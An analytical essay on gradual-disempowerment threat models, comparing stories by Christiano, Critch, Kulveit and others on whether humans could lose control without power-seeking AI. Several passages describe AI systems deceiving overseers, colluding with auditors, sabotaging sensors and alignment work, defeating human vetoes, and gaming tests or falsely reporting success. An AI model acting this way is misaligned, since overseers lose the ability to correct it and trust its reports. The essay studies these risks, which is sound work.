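In the electricity thought experiment, researchers find that using electricity would eventually make the future worse than it could have been. Clarke expects that people would look for ways to modify the grid, and some would try to discredit the research, but they wouldn't give up electricity. AI could be even harder to give up. Once most doctors and lawyers are AI systems, societies will save money by closing medical and law schools, and eventually nobody will be left who could take over the work.

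Opposition can be mild or strong, and only the strong form requires AI systems that seek influence. In the mild form, the systems do so well on their measures that people don't notice anything is wrong. Clarke imagines a police AI that has to minimise complaints by the end of each day. It might offer better protection to people who don't complain, but it wouldn't run a long advertising campaign to convince the public that complaining is useless, because that wouldn't reduce complaints in time. In the strong form, a more general system with a longer horizon could split a reform movement, undermine its leaders or cut the funding for research into better-aimed AI, and it would be seeking influence as a means to its proxy.

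Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, doubted that AI would stay at the mild end. In a comment on Clarke's post, she argued that companies and governments have strong incentives to build systems that can plan for the long term, because such planning brings large economic, political and military returns. If she is right, the daily police AI is a temporary stage.

### Delay or permanence

Clarke thinks dependency and opposition make the loss permanent, while the other three mechanisms mainly lead people to rely on AI in the first place. Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for his *Alignment Newsletter*, largely agreed. He wrote that dependency and opposition capture the reasons he expects lock-in, and that the other mechanisms are relevant but less important.

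The historical precedents Clarke found give little support to the middle position, which would be strong if dependency were enough by itself.

Collective action problems, regulatory capture and ambiguity all delayed the response to climate change. Power companies that burn fossil fuels outcompete those that don't, five oil companies have spent €251 million lobbying the European Union since 2010, and scientists reached a consensus only in the 1990s. But the physics of the climate makes the damage irreversible, and nothing comparable would stop people from replacing a bad proxy.

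Farming is the best example of dependency. It may have made life worse on average for thousands of years, through epidemics, physical strain and a poorer diet, although there is some dispute about the evidence from ancient skeletons. Farming communities grew larger and displaced the foragers around them. After a few generations they had too many people to feed by hunting and gathering, and had probably lost some of the skills. A return to the old life was no longer possible, so nobody had to oppose it. However, dependency locked in farming but not the misery that came with it. People kept farming and eventually lived much better.

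In the third case, New Zealand, the Māori permanently lost much of their influence. They were the only inhabitants in 1769. Trade with the British made them better off at first, and any tribe that refused to trade land for guns risked devastation by tribes that had guns. The British paid very little for the land, buying more than 30% of the country in 1848 for around 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. Around 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing that it would bring more settlers. Once the British were established, they broke agreements about land use, confiscated land under an act of 1863 and fought wars. By 1872 they had a great deal of control over the country's future.

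Clarke and Shah both thought this case fitted Part I well, but it also involves influence-seekers. The British had their own aims and kept extending their control to achieve them. The case therefore illustrates a slow loss of power to an opponent, but it provides little evidence about whether people could lose power for good without one.

Another weakness of dependency as an explanation is that a society that can't do without AI may still be able to change what its AI aims at, much as a country can replace its coal plants without giving up electricity. If the systems don't resist, their operators can retrain them. So dependency makes automation permanent, but it preserves the wrong aims only while nobody can build better-aimed systems that work about as well, or nobody can tell that the aims are wrong. Clarke partly concedes this. He brings in opposition to answer a reader who thinks people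 will eventually notice the problem and make a proper attempt to fix it, even if that means retraining and disruption.

Clarke left open how bad the locked-in world would be. People might slowly die out, or live healthy but empty lives in addictive virtual worlds. They might also end up better off than today but use only 1% of the resources they could have reached in space, which Clarke thinks is the version Christiano had in mind. People might even correct the proxies often enough to get much of what they value.

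Clarke's example of a harmful proxy is CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime and judge officers. New York's reported crime fell by 80% in one year, but officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. Bad proxies can evidently coexist with some real improvement, though Clarke suspects the pressure to hit targets left cities less safe than they would otherwise have been. Donald Hobson, who came up with the crime report form, doubted that any of the gentler outcomes would last. He argued that a law enforcement AI that optimised hard enough would eventually rewire people's brains to make them law-abiding, and that people would be very bad at defending their resources against such systems.

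### A story in which everything looks good

Christiano returned to the subject in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), which describes in much more detail how AI systems could come to resist correction without scheming from the start. The failure is "outer" because it lies in what training rewards. The systems learn exactly the goal they were trained on, which is to make things look good to people, including people who check again later. Christiano didn't consider this the most likely outcome. In the story, alignment is harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected.

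AI systems start building factories, managing investments and designing weapons, and soon people can judge them only by results. The early failures are crude. An AI financial adviser puts its client into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report excellent earnings that don't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as the enemy corrupts the communications to make everything there seem fine.

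People fix these problems competently. They penalise fraud that comes to light later, audit the auditors, and add so many cameras and satellites that tampering with one doesn't help. The systems learn to avoid anything that people will eventually discover and dislike. Meanwhile, the automated economy becomes impossible to follow. Chief executives sound as if they understand their companies only because AI assistants write their talking points. People could still shut everything down, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant, and the benefits of the automated economy, such as beautiful new homes, give people another reason to keep it running.

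Then the warnings stop being useful, because nobody can tell a real alarm from a false one. The AI watchdogs that people train to look for danger always find some, and sceptical AI auditors always report a problem that they can't demonstrate in a way people would understand. In the end machines plant vulnerabilities in the sensors, seize the data centres and replace the training data with "images of optimal news forever". They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

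The systems deceive people from the beginning, but regulators close the Ponzi scheme without resistance, and the watchdogs' failures don't stop people from repairing the damage. The AI systems first resist human correction when they sabotage the sensors. Christiano explained in the comments that the machines running the sensor networks deliberately add weaknesses to let in attackers who will help keep up appearances. The systems then take control of things nobody meant them to control, because this is the surest way to keep the reports good. They don't value power for itself, but the story again depends on AI systems that seek influence, and this is what makes the loss final.

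One commenter wondered why no inspector AI would expose the plan and collect a reward. Christiano answered that the plan would have to be one people couldn't recognise as clearly bad even with all the catches pointed out. He thought this was one of the big ways the story was more pessimistic than his own expectations.

If the story stopped before the sabotage, people would be rich and healthy but would have lost track of their own economy. That is frightening, but states could still agree to slow down together. Christiano thought such an agreement was feasible, and perhaps the easiest way to avoid the failure. Badly aimed systems without hidden goals also give people more time. He noted that systems with hidden goals would usually cause failure earlier, and that more sensors would do much less to stop them.

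### Davidson's version without power-seeking

The AI researcher Tom Davidson went further in removing power-seeking from the story. In his rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he discusses the thesis that replacing human labour and thought with AI removes what keeps economies, cultures and states serving people. He was sceptical of the thesis, but tried to make the strongest case he could for it in a world where developers have prevented unwanted power-seeking and AI still doesn't quite do what people want.

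In his scenario, about twenty companies in several rival blocs develop the most advanced AI, and hundreds more adapt and sell it. Systems that spend some of their effort on their own goals have a big competitive advantage. Eventually anyone who wants to compete has to use superintelligent AI that gives its owner a tiny bit of value and diverts more than 99% to things worthless by human standards. Using it helps each user compete with the others, but humanity as a whole controls less and less.

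People adopt beliefs that excuse this. Some say they have no standing to judge an AI that wants to make paperclips. Some take up AI rights or successionism, the view that AI should inherit the future from humanity. Others say they don't care what happens in twenty years. Customers dislike AI that tells them what they are losing, so developers gradually stop offering it. People who see the problem are less keen to start AI companies, and those who start one anyway tend to adjust their beliefs to feel better about it. Governments can't agree to stop, partly because neither side will let the other's AI inspect its training data and code. Without that inspection, neither AI can trust the other's commitments.

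Some simple arithmetic shows how much the scenario demands. Suppose a misaligned system creates value *V* and its owner receives a share *s* of it. An aligned system creates only (1 − *t*)*V*, but its owner receives everything. Here *t* is the alignment tax, the performance lost by using an aligned system in place of a misaligned one. An owner who cares only about that income will choose the misaligned system if

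*s* > 1 − *t*, or equivalently *t* > 1 − *s*

The alignment tax is the productivity lost by using an aligned system instead of a misaligned one. If owners receive 80% of the value a misaligned system produces, a tax above 20% is enough to make them prefer it. If they receive only 1%, the tax would have to exceed 99%, which is hard to believe. But a government in an arms race may care about everything its AI systems can produce, including what they keep, and a successionist may count the paperclips as a benefit. The ideologies are therefore essential to Davidson's scenario, since without them or intense rivalry people would switch to aligned AI long before the misaligned systems' share reached 99%.

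The scenario also comes close to using the agentic premise. A system that diverts resources to paperclips already controls those resources, and could make more paperclips with more of them. Unlike an influence-seeker, it would give the resources back if people insisted. The loss is permanent only if people never insist, and Davidson admitted to some confusion about why they would never manage to do so.

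He concluded that the threat is coherent but much less worrying than power-seeking AI. He expected power to be in fewer hands than the scenario assumes, which would make coordination easier. He also doubted that culture would change so much, because radical changes often happen as an older generation dies off, and he didn't expect that to happen here. A commenter replied that old people mostly lose their influence well before they die, once they leave work and fall out of touch.

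### Whether half-aligned AI would stay that way

Davidson's more basic objection was that the scenario needs AI to remain slightly misaligned. If AI is badly misaligned, the danger is the familiar one of AI seizing power, and if it is well aligned, he thinks the scenario fails. Yet during the years the scenario takes to play out, people would have millions of superintelligent systems working on alignment, thinking more than 100 times as fast as humans.

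Davidson therefore suggested that there might be two "basins of attraction", or outcomes toward which the process tends. If the systems are aligned well enough to make some progress on alignment, they help build better-aligned successors, which make more progress. If they aren't, the work stalls, and one reason people might not notice is that the AI is sabotaging it and pretending to be aligned. In that case, the story would again involve AI that seeks influence. Davidson thought an AI that cared only about its reward might fit neither outcome, because it would have no interest in solving alignment or in preventing others from solving it. He thought people would probably notice this, but allowed that it might persist.

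The hopeful half of this argument goes back to Christiano's essay "Corrigibility", quoted in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*. A corrigible AI accepts correction and helps with it. Christiano argued that such an AI would want its successors to share its overseer's preferences, even if it did not yet understand them perfectly, so errors should shrink from one generation to the next. But he expected an ordinary agent with a distorted version of those preferences to pass the distortion on. An AI that is close to the right goal but has no particular wish for people to correct it might therefore stay half-aligned.

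Engineers would still have to help correct the system. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (Gillen, 2025) describes the basin as an abstract picture of a familiar process in which engineers test a system, understand what went wrong and design a fix. If the tests miss the fault, nothing moves the system towards alignment.

One of the two main replies to Davidson is that a solution to alignment might exist and go unused. A co-author of the work he was criticising commented that the alignment tax could be very large, so competition would keep companies from adopting aligned systems even if they knew how to build them. This reply avoids the question of whether AI would solve alignment, but it assumes that all those AI researchers couldn't make the tax small.

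Davidson himself gave the other reply. Outer alignment means rewarding the right thing, and working out what people would want on reflection may become harder as AI does more complicated work. Millions of AI researchers might make steady progress and still fall behind, especially if the rest of the economy grows faster than their research effort. This seems the stronger reply because it doesn't depend on anyone turning down a good product.

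Recent experiments give Davidson's hopeful basin some support. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten failures in small language models, including deception, power-seeking and reward hacking. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them for up to 48 hours. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The researchers also collected ideas for seven of the failures from 28 experienced humans. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, although the humans had no chance to refine theirs.

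However, each of those failures already had good public benchmarks. Slow-failure stories are about damage that the available measures don't detect, and an agent that raises benchmark scores is itself optimising a proxy. Chen and colleagues guarded against this with the hidden tests and open-ended audits, which worked because people already knew what deception or reward hacking looks like.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when people don't have such a check. It describes a case that Davidson's two basins leave out, in which AI systems doing alignment research neither finish the work nor sabotage it, but produce convincing results with mistakes that nobody catches. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Current models already cut corners when a task is too hard. Given impossible coding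 tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples.

Even correct results can mislead if people combine them badly. Suppose ten safety tests each have a one in ten chance of missing a dangerous system. If the misses are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. But if there is a 5% chance that a shared false assumption makes all ten miss the system, the combined chance is at least 5%. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI to make shared errors harder to spot, because systems with the same weights and training data will tend to make the same mistakes.

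Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful. He thinks AI could do a huge amount of the research that people can check by experiment or formal proof, and that this work would help people safely automate the rest. Bowkis and colleagues agree that iteration corrects errors in most fields, but point out that in alignment a single overconfident assessment could lead people to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

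Their argument shows that half-aligned AI could fail to complete its task without sabotaging anything. But in the disaster they envision, researchers deploy a scheming AI because they wrongly believe it is safe, so an influence-seeker still does the final damage. Badly aimed AI would be enough only if the undetected mistakes left later systems with aims that are wrong but don't include seeking influence, and people kept missing those mistakes indefinitely.

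## The view that competition is enough even with obedient AI

The stories so far involve flawed AI systems, which either seek influence or chase a bad proxy. Some researchers think competition could cause people to lose control of the future even if every system did more or less what its operator wanted. They argue that an operator who keeps people involved in decisions falls behind one who doesn't, so people drop out of one role after another until very little depends on them. If this is right, the catastrophe doesn't need the agentic premise, and getting each AI system to obey its operator won't prevent it.

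### The production web

In 2021, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch told a detailed story of this kind in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Software companies start selling "management assistants" that read a firm's accounts and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that the software can run their staff directly. Firms that let it respond faster and negotiate better, and the others have to copy them or fall behind.

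The most automated firms, in sectors such as construction, materials and utilities, begin to trade mainly with one another. Together with robotic manufacturers, they can build almost anything without outside help. Critch calls this network the production web. Within a few years the firms replace nearly all their workers, giving them generous retirement packages. They abandon ordinary banks because human-run payment systems are too slow, and auditors lose the paper trail.

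Meanwhile the firms sell people a great many goods at very low prices, so nobody can make a legal case that they do harm. Even their boards can't tell whether the firms are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the facilities are too widespread, too well guarded and too necessary to shut down. As the firms keep producing, they gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but machines don't, until people die out.

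### When it doesn't matter who does what

Critch told several versions of the story, with different details but the same ending. In the second version, the software replaces engineers first and managers later. In the third, some banks keep up by automating, and regulators demand regular reports on how each firm's plans will benefit society. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the firms, and their economies boom. Stricter countries follow them or become irrelevant.

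All the versions involve a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same outcome regardless of which agents carry out which steps. Critch's example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can take the lead without changing the destination. Sometimes it is easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one person not to go.

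In the production web, the process is competitive pressure to produce. It works as a control loop in which slow producers lose business to faster ones, and eventually all humans count as slow. How quickly this happens depends on how much human involvement slows a firm down. Suppose two firms start at the same size, but one grows 2% faster each year because, unlike the other, it doesn't wait for humans to approve its decisions. After 35 years, the firm that waits is half the size of its rival. If the difference is 20%, this takes less than four years. A law that made every firm wait would remove the difference at once, unless firms could move to a country without such a law, as they do in Critch's third version.

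Critch thought developers should still give AI systems strong preferences against sidelining or killing people. He also wanted societies to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level and build better ways for rivals to cooperate, because correcting or shutting down one system or company does not stop the process.

His clearest example of a catastrophe without influence-seekers is a war. Two countries use AI to watch each other's arsenals, and each has promised all-out retaliation against an attack. In one version the systems retaliate automatically, and in the other human officers retaliate based on the systems' information. In both versions, a single malfunction kills everyone. The cause is the policy of deterrence, and nothing in the story seeks power. But this war is over before anyone can intervene, whereas a slow catastrophe story has to explain why people don't intervene over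 many years.

The firms in Critch's production web story are also less obedient than the theory suggests. Critch wrote that each firm could loosely be described as maximising production, but that its true objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters", tuned on whatever made good business sense early on. A firm that pursues such objectives until its shareholders suffocate is misaligned by any ordinary standard. Christiano and Kosoy, among others, replied that AI that really served its owners would not behave like this. Critch's story shows that competition could make firms hand over control, but extinction then follows partly because the systems have the wrong goals.

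### The argument of "Gradual Disempowerment"

In January 2025 Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), extended the argument from firms to whole societies. They published a version at the International Conference on Machine Learning the same year, under the title *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. The argument consists of six claims:

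1. Large social systems, such as economies and governments, serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems serving them in two ways: explicitly, by actions such as voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems can't run without human labour and thought.
3. When AI takes over that labour and thought, both kinds of control weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
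4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so drift in one can make drift in the others worse.
6. If enough of them drift together, people will probably lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

Implicit control is the more original idea, and it is easy to overlook because every society has had it. A general who wants to fire on a crowd needs soldiers who will do it. Their possible refusal limits what the general can order, even if they have never voted. If machines do the shooting, that limit disappears without any change to the constitution.

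| System | Explicit control | Implicit control | What changes when AI replaces people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | People choose what to buy and where to invest | Firms need workers and must pay them | Wages shrink as a share of income, so people's purchases direct less of what firms produce |
| Culture | People choose what to read, believe and pass on | Ideas need human minds to create and spread them | AI systems create and spread ideas, including ones that are bad for people |
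| State | People vote, protest and go to court | Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers | Governments can pay their way and enforce their orders without citizens' cooperation |

In the economy, each step is an ordinary business decision. A firm replaces its accountants with software because it is cheaper, and its rivals do the same. The people who lose their wages can no longer buy much, so production gradually shifts towards what automated firms and governments buy.

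The argument about culture is about which ideas survive. In the past, beliefs that left their followers starving or unable to work tended to die out with them. Davidson, who is sceptical of much of the thesis, says in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that it is a great point that cultures have had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive, but no longer have to once AI does the work.

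Part of this shift may come before AI systems compete with people on their own. Douglas and his co-author David Duvenaud also worked on *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models. It predicts that people will first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. If the humans on these teams have largely stopped judging for themselves, their work may express values that people working without AI wouldn't have chosen. The teams could still win because they are more efficient. The economy would then fill with misaligned work, even though a person had approved every piece.

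### Rentier states, kings and wages

Kulveit and colleagues compare states in an automated economy to rentier states, which live mainly on income from oil or other natural resources and so depend less on taxing their citizens. A government that needs taxes has a reason to want healthy, educated people who more or less consent to its rule, but one funded by oil can ignore them. AI could put every government in this position, with automated firms supplying the revenue.

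The comparison with oil states makes the third claim believable, although there are exceptions such as Norway, which had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and kept them. The comparison gives less support to the sixth claim, because the rulers of oil states are people who seek influence and benefit greatly from the arrangement. It shows what power-hungry people do when they no longer need the public. A state with nobody like that in charge might behave differently.

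One of Duvenaud's historical examples has the same difficulty. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he pointed to the English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution, who owned all the land and had all the political connections but largely missed out on the enormous new source of wealth. Kings started with absolute power and ended up as figureheads. These cases show that people can keep their legal ownership and titles after losing the power that once came with them, which matters for anyone who hopes to stay in control by owning shares. But the factory owners and parliaments that took over from the lords and kings wanted the wealth and power they gained.

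The economic mechanism also depends on how far wages fall. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models labour income as the share of tasks that only people can do approaches zero. Displacement leaves fewer tasks for people, while augmentation makes each person more productive at the tasks that remain. If the two effects simply multiplied, a tenfold rise in productivity at those tasks would offset a fall in people's share of tasks from 10% to 1%. In the model, enough augmentation or investment in physical capital can keep labour income from disappearing even near full automation.

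This is good news about living standards, but it only partly answers the argument about control. A few specialists who do the last 1% of tasks could threaten to strike, but everyone else would have nothing to withhold. Their income could also hold steady while the rest of the economy grew a thousandfold, leaving them in control of a thousandth of their original share.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

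*Gradual Disempowerment* uses this difference between what people have and what share they control throughout. In relative disempowerment, people lose influence compared with AI systems and the institutions that run on them, but may live well and even grow richer. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer reliably meet their own needs. A pensioner who lives comfortably in an automated city but can't affect any decision about it is relatively disempowered. If automated firms then outbid the city for land and electricity, and nobody can stop them, the pensioner may become absolutely disempowered too.

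Whether relative disempowerment is already an existential catastrophe depends on whether people can get out of it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and permanently lack any realistic way to restore it. Dependence on AI doesn't have to produce either condition. People often delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules or take the authority back.

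Kulveit and colleagues argue that the pensioner's city stays as it is because the institutions that could correct a failing one are drifting away from people's interests too. If the economy stops serving people, voters can elect a government that taxes it, and if the government stops listening, newspapers can turn the public against it. But firms with growing economic power can pay for lobbying and shape the news, and changes in what people believe affect which laws they will accept. Rescuing one institution may also just move the problem to another. If a government taxes automated firms heavily and pays everyone an income, people are safe from the firms but depend entirely on the government, which doesn't need them for anything.

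This makes it believable that failures could happen together without anyone coordinating them, but it doesn't show that every rescue would fail. The government in the example may keep paying for centuries, and the argument is incomplete without a reason why it would stop.

### What "no coordinated power-seeking" leaves open

Kulveit and colleagues state that the process requires no "coordinated power-seeking" by AI systems. The systems therefore need not conspire, but several other possibilities remain.

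One possibility is uncoordinated power-seeking. The influence-seekers in Part II of Christiano's story don't have to coordinate either, so the phrase doesn't distinguish the two accounts. Another possibility is ordinary misalignment. Davidson accepted that some of the paths in the paper involve no explicit power-seeking by AI, but thought they still relied on misaligned AI.

The paper's conclusion goes further and describes people losing their place "not by any deliberate or even agentic action". This would exclude both possibilities. It is also much harder to defend, because it means that nothing in the story acts to keep people out at any point.

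Some commentators accept the strong version. Zvi Mowshowitz, a widely read writer on AI, argued in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that the problem arises even if the world survives the faster disasters, and said he knew of no good solution.

Two formal papers from 2026 help to separate drift from power-seeking. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models one person with one AI adviser. At each step the person follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway, so the next state of the world follows the mixture

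(1 − ε) × (the person's own behaviour) + ε × (the advised behaviour)

ε changes over time because reliance grows when the person uses the adviser and fades when they don't. An adviser that cultivates reliance therefore uses the influence it has now to gain more later. In the model, ε also rises when a merely useful adviser gives good directions every day, so the person gradually becomes dependent in both cases. But when they try to stop, the useful adviser lets ε fall, whereas an adviser that wants influence has a reason to keep it high.

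*The Veto Variable* (2026) reaches the same end state as Kulveit and colleagues, in which people keep formal authority that no longer has any force, but by a different route. It considers a single AI system with a duty to protect human welfare and no rivals. People's power to overrule the system is a disadvantage to it, so its best strategy may be to leave that power formally in place but make it ineffective. The paper treats the agreement between the two routes as evidence that people should worry about the end state however they might arrive there. That is sensible advice for a regulator, but the AI in *The Veto Variable* works to reduce human control, and the competitive route is supposed to lead to the same end state without any AI doing that.

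### Accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, offers another account that doesn't require a scheming AI. She contrasts the "decisive" hypothesis, in which a superintelligent system causes an abrupt catastrophe, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms from AI weaken a society's ability to recover from shocks, until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. She wants researchers to stop treating existential risks and everyday social harms as separate subjects, because everyday harms could add up to an existential risk.

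Her illustration, the "perfect storm MISTER", is set in 2040. MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and fake recordings are so common that people can no longer hold a rational public debate. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments struggling with crises and failing infrastructure at home can't organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

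Kasirzadeh's scenario would read almost the same without any influence-seeking AI. She mentions networks of hijacked devices with "agentic abilities" and describes the attack on the grids as orchestrated, but she gives no AI system a motive for it. Criminals or a hostile state could have launched it. The harms that weaken society before the attack come from governments that spy, companies that automate and people who spread lies.

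In Kasirzadeh's story institutions break down, whereas in Kulveit and colleagues' they keep working but leave people behind. A collapse affects everyone, so her story doesn't need influence-seekers to explain why the powerful lose out too. It is weaker at explaining why the collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic did show how fast a shock can spread, but countries also recovered from it. A collapse that destroyed the data centres would also remove much of the technology that caused it. Influence-seekers that survived the blackout, as in Christiano's story, would explain why people couldn't rebuild. Without them, Kasirzadeh has to rely on the damage being enormous.

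Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both accounts from a sociologist's point of view. He argues that they include only feedback loops that make things worse, and show societies sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He expects people to react to what they think is coming, through political movements and open conflict, long before the technology forces them out. Expectations about AI could change its course, just as a rumour can start a run that ruins a bank even if the rumour is false.

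The criticism is a little too strong for Kasirzadeh, whose account includes citizens who resist surveillance. Governments respond with more surveillance, so the resistance makes the problem worse. But she and Kulveit's group both rely on opposition failing everywhere and permanently, and neither says much about how it would be defeated.

### Models of the drift

Some recent formal work tries to derive the outcome from stated assumptions. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) treats people and AI systems as two populations. Alignment decays unless people keep restoring it, and their effort is limited. If the number of AI systems doubles every year while human effort stays the same, each system gets about a thousandth as much attention after ten years. The paper proves that under its assumptions this dilution eventually eliminates alignment. The human population then shrinks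 to zero if people need some minimum amount of alignment to survive and

M × γ_A > γ_H

Here γ_A and γ_H are the growth rates of the AI and human populations, and M is the number of steps the AI population takes for each step the human population takes. The condition means the AI population can outgrow the human population even without human help.

In a second result, people free-ride. Everyone benefits when somebody makes the effort to favour aligned systems over misaligned ones, so each person leaves it to others, and alignment disappears even if AI systems still depend on people technologically.

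No system in the model has to want power for this to happen, which supports the claim that numbers and neglect can be enough to start the drift. But people die out in the model because the systems stop being aligned, so it isn't a model of obedient AI. The growth condition is also a strong assumption, because an AI population that keeps growing after people want it to stop has already escaped their control. And the dilution disappears if aligned systems can do the work of restoring alignment, which is the hope behind automating alignment research.

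*The enrichment paradox* (2026) models a gentler trap, in which people lose skills they no longer practise. The model is inspired by the bacterium *Buchnera*, whose genome shrank from about 4,300 genes to 580 as its insect host took over functions the bacterium had once performed. The paper also cites endoscopists who had AI help with colonoscopies for 12 weeks. When the AI was taken away, their detection rate for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, was 21% lower. In the model, once human ability is close to zero, recovery takes longer than any institution would plan for.

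Of these accounts, this comes closest to describing a lock-in with no adversary. It improves on the comparison with electricity because it explains why a society that wanted to go back might be unable to. But in the same model, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI preserves most of their ability, and occasional AI failures also help by giving people practice. If such a modest rule could prevent the lock-in, the argument has to explain why nobody adopts it, and that explanation again depends on competition.

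### Agents that come back at the end

These accounts start with people making ordinary decisions, but something that defends itself tends to appear near the end.

In the production web, people can't stop the firms partly because their facilities are "well-defended". Any factory has a fence against thieves, but one that can hold out against its own shareholders and government has power that nobody meant it to have, and something in the firm must have decided to build those defences. The fourth and fastest version in Critch's post makes the influence-seeking explicit. Automated organisations that trade in a digital currency leak information to make companies more willing to deal with them, give homeowners cars and yachts to discourage regulation, and send armed drones to visit heads of state who hesitate over a treaty. They do this to produce and trade more, so they seek influence as a means,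 which is enough for the agentic premise.

In Critch's third version, people do at least some of the work of defending the firms, so nobody has to arm a factory. Governments find that they can't shut the firms down without a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them. This protection lasts only while the firms keep people fed. When the water runs out, the firms' supporters have strong reason to change sides, so the final step to extinction requires defences that hold against everyone.

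Kulveit and colleagues treat the state similarly. In their extreme case, a government that no longer needs its citizens keeps optimising for its own persistence at their expense. This is an influence-seeking pattern in an institution, and it doesn't require any single AI system to seek influence. About a year later, co-author David Krueger wrote more directly in *ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment* that one can think of companies and governments as "agents" driven by goals such as quarterly profits or national security, and that AI may have to focus more and more on acquiring power so that other AI doesn't outcompete it. He also thinks one of the most likely outcomes is that the same competition makes developers reckless and produces a rogue AI along the way. GideonF (2025), in *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs*, a project that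 four of the Kulveit paper's co-authors mentored, lists both competition and "influence-seeking behaviour" within social and political systems as causes.

The argument doesn't need AI systems that seek influence to explain how people become unnecessary or come to control a tiny share of a rich world. Firms that want to save money and governments that don't want to fall behind are enough. The argument could even explain how people lose access to land and energy, if automated firms outbid them.

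But somebody then has to enforce those purchases against a population that can't eat, even though feeding it would take a very small part of what an automated economy produces. If the police and the army still obey human officials, those officials would have to prefer the firms to their own citizens, and the story becomes one about a few people holding all the power. If the police and the army don't obey, they are misaligned at the least, and are holding on to power against the people who are supposed to command them. Competition alone doesn't explain this enforcement, so the strongest form of the thesis, in which everybody loses everything and nothing acts to bring it about, still lacks an explanation of its final step.

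## The view that what remains is a problem people can correct

Without AI that resists correction, a slow-failure story describes familiar problems. Factories pollute rivers because somebody else pays for the damage, companies lobby against rules that would cost them money, and public agencies chase targets that don't serve their purpose. People usually notice late and repair only part of the harm, but they haven't lost control of their future as a result. Sceptics think the same will be true of badly aimed AI.

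Tobias Baumann wrote in a comment under Christiano's post that organisations have always optimised what is easy to measure and that companies regularly seek influence, yet people can usually keep them in check to some extent. He asked why powerful AI should make any of this worse. Christiano replied that machine learning is biased towards measurable goals, though he agreed that AI needn't always have this bias. His answer explains why a society would get more of these problems, but not why it would lose the ability to fix them.

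### Keeping power away from AI systems

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest statement of the sceptical view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to change most jobs, but over decades, because companies, professions and laws change slowly however fast the technology improves.

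Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, which is its ability to change its surroundings. They accept that capabilities may keep rising indefinitely. Many alignment researchers assume that very capable systems will end up powerful, so they try to make sure that such systems have the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep the systems from becoming powerful, using methods from ordinary engineering. Auditors check a system before and during use, circuit breakers halt it when it crosses a safety threshold, and a rule of "least privilege" gives each program only the access that its task requires. For example, a police AI could plan patrols but would have no access to the form on which citizens report crimes.

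They call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss, meaning that further research could show the true risk to be zero. Asteroid risks can be speculative in this sense. In early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but whether it would hit was already determined, and further measurements settled the question. No amount of measurement now would settle whether a nuclear war will happen.

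Their main reason for doubt is that organisations give a system important work only after it has done well in minor jobs. A robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before they let it run a factory.

This catches the robot because it misbehaves early. An influence-seeker of the kind in Christiano's Part II would behave well early on, obeying the traffic laws and paying for the paperclips. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this objection, and also that leading models have already shown some deception, but they treat deception as an engineering problem. They argue that testers can examine a system's internals, use other AI to detect deception, and add defences outside the system in case the tests fail. In Christiano's terms, they are relying on society's immune systems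 to keep their advantage over influence-seekers.

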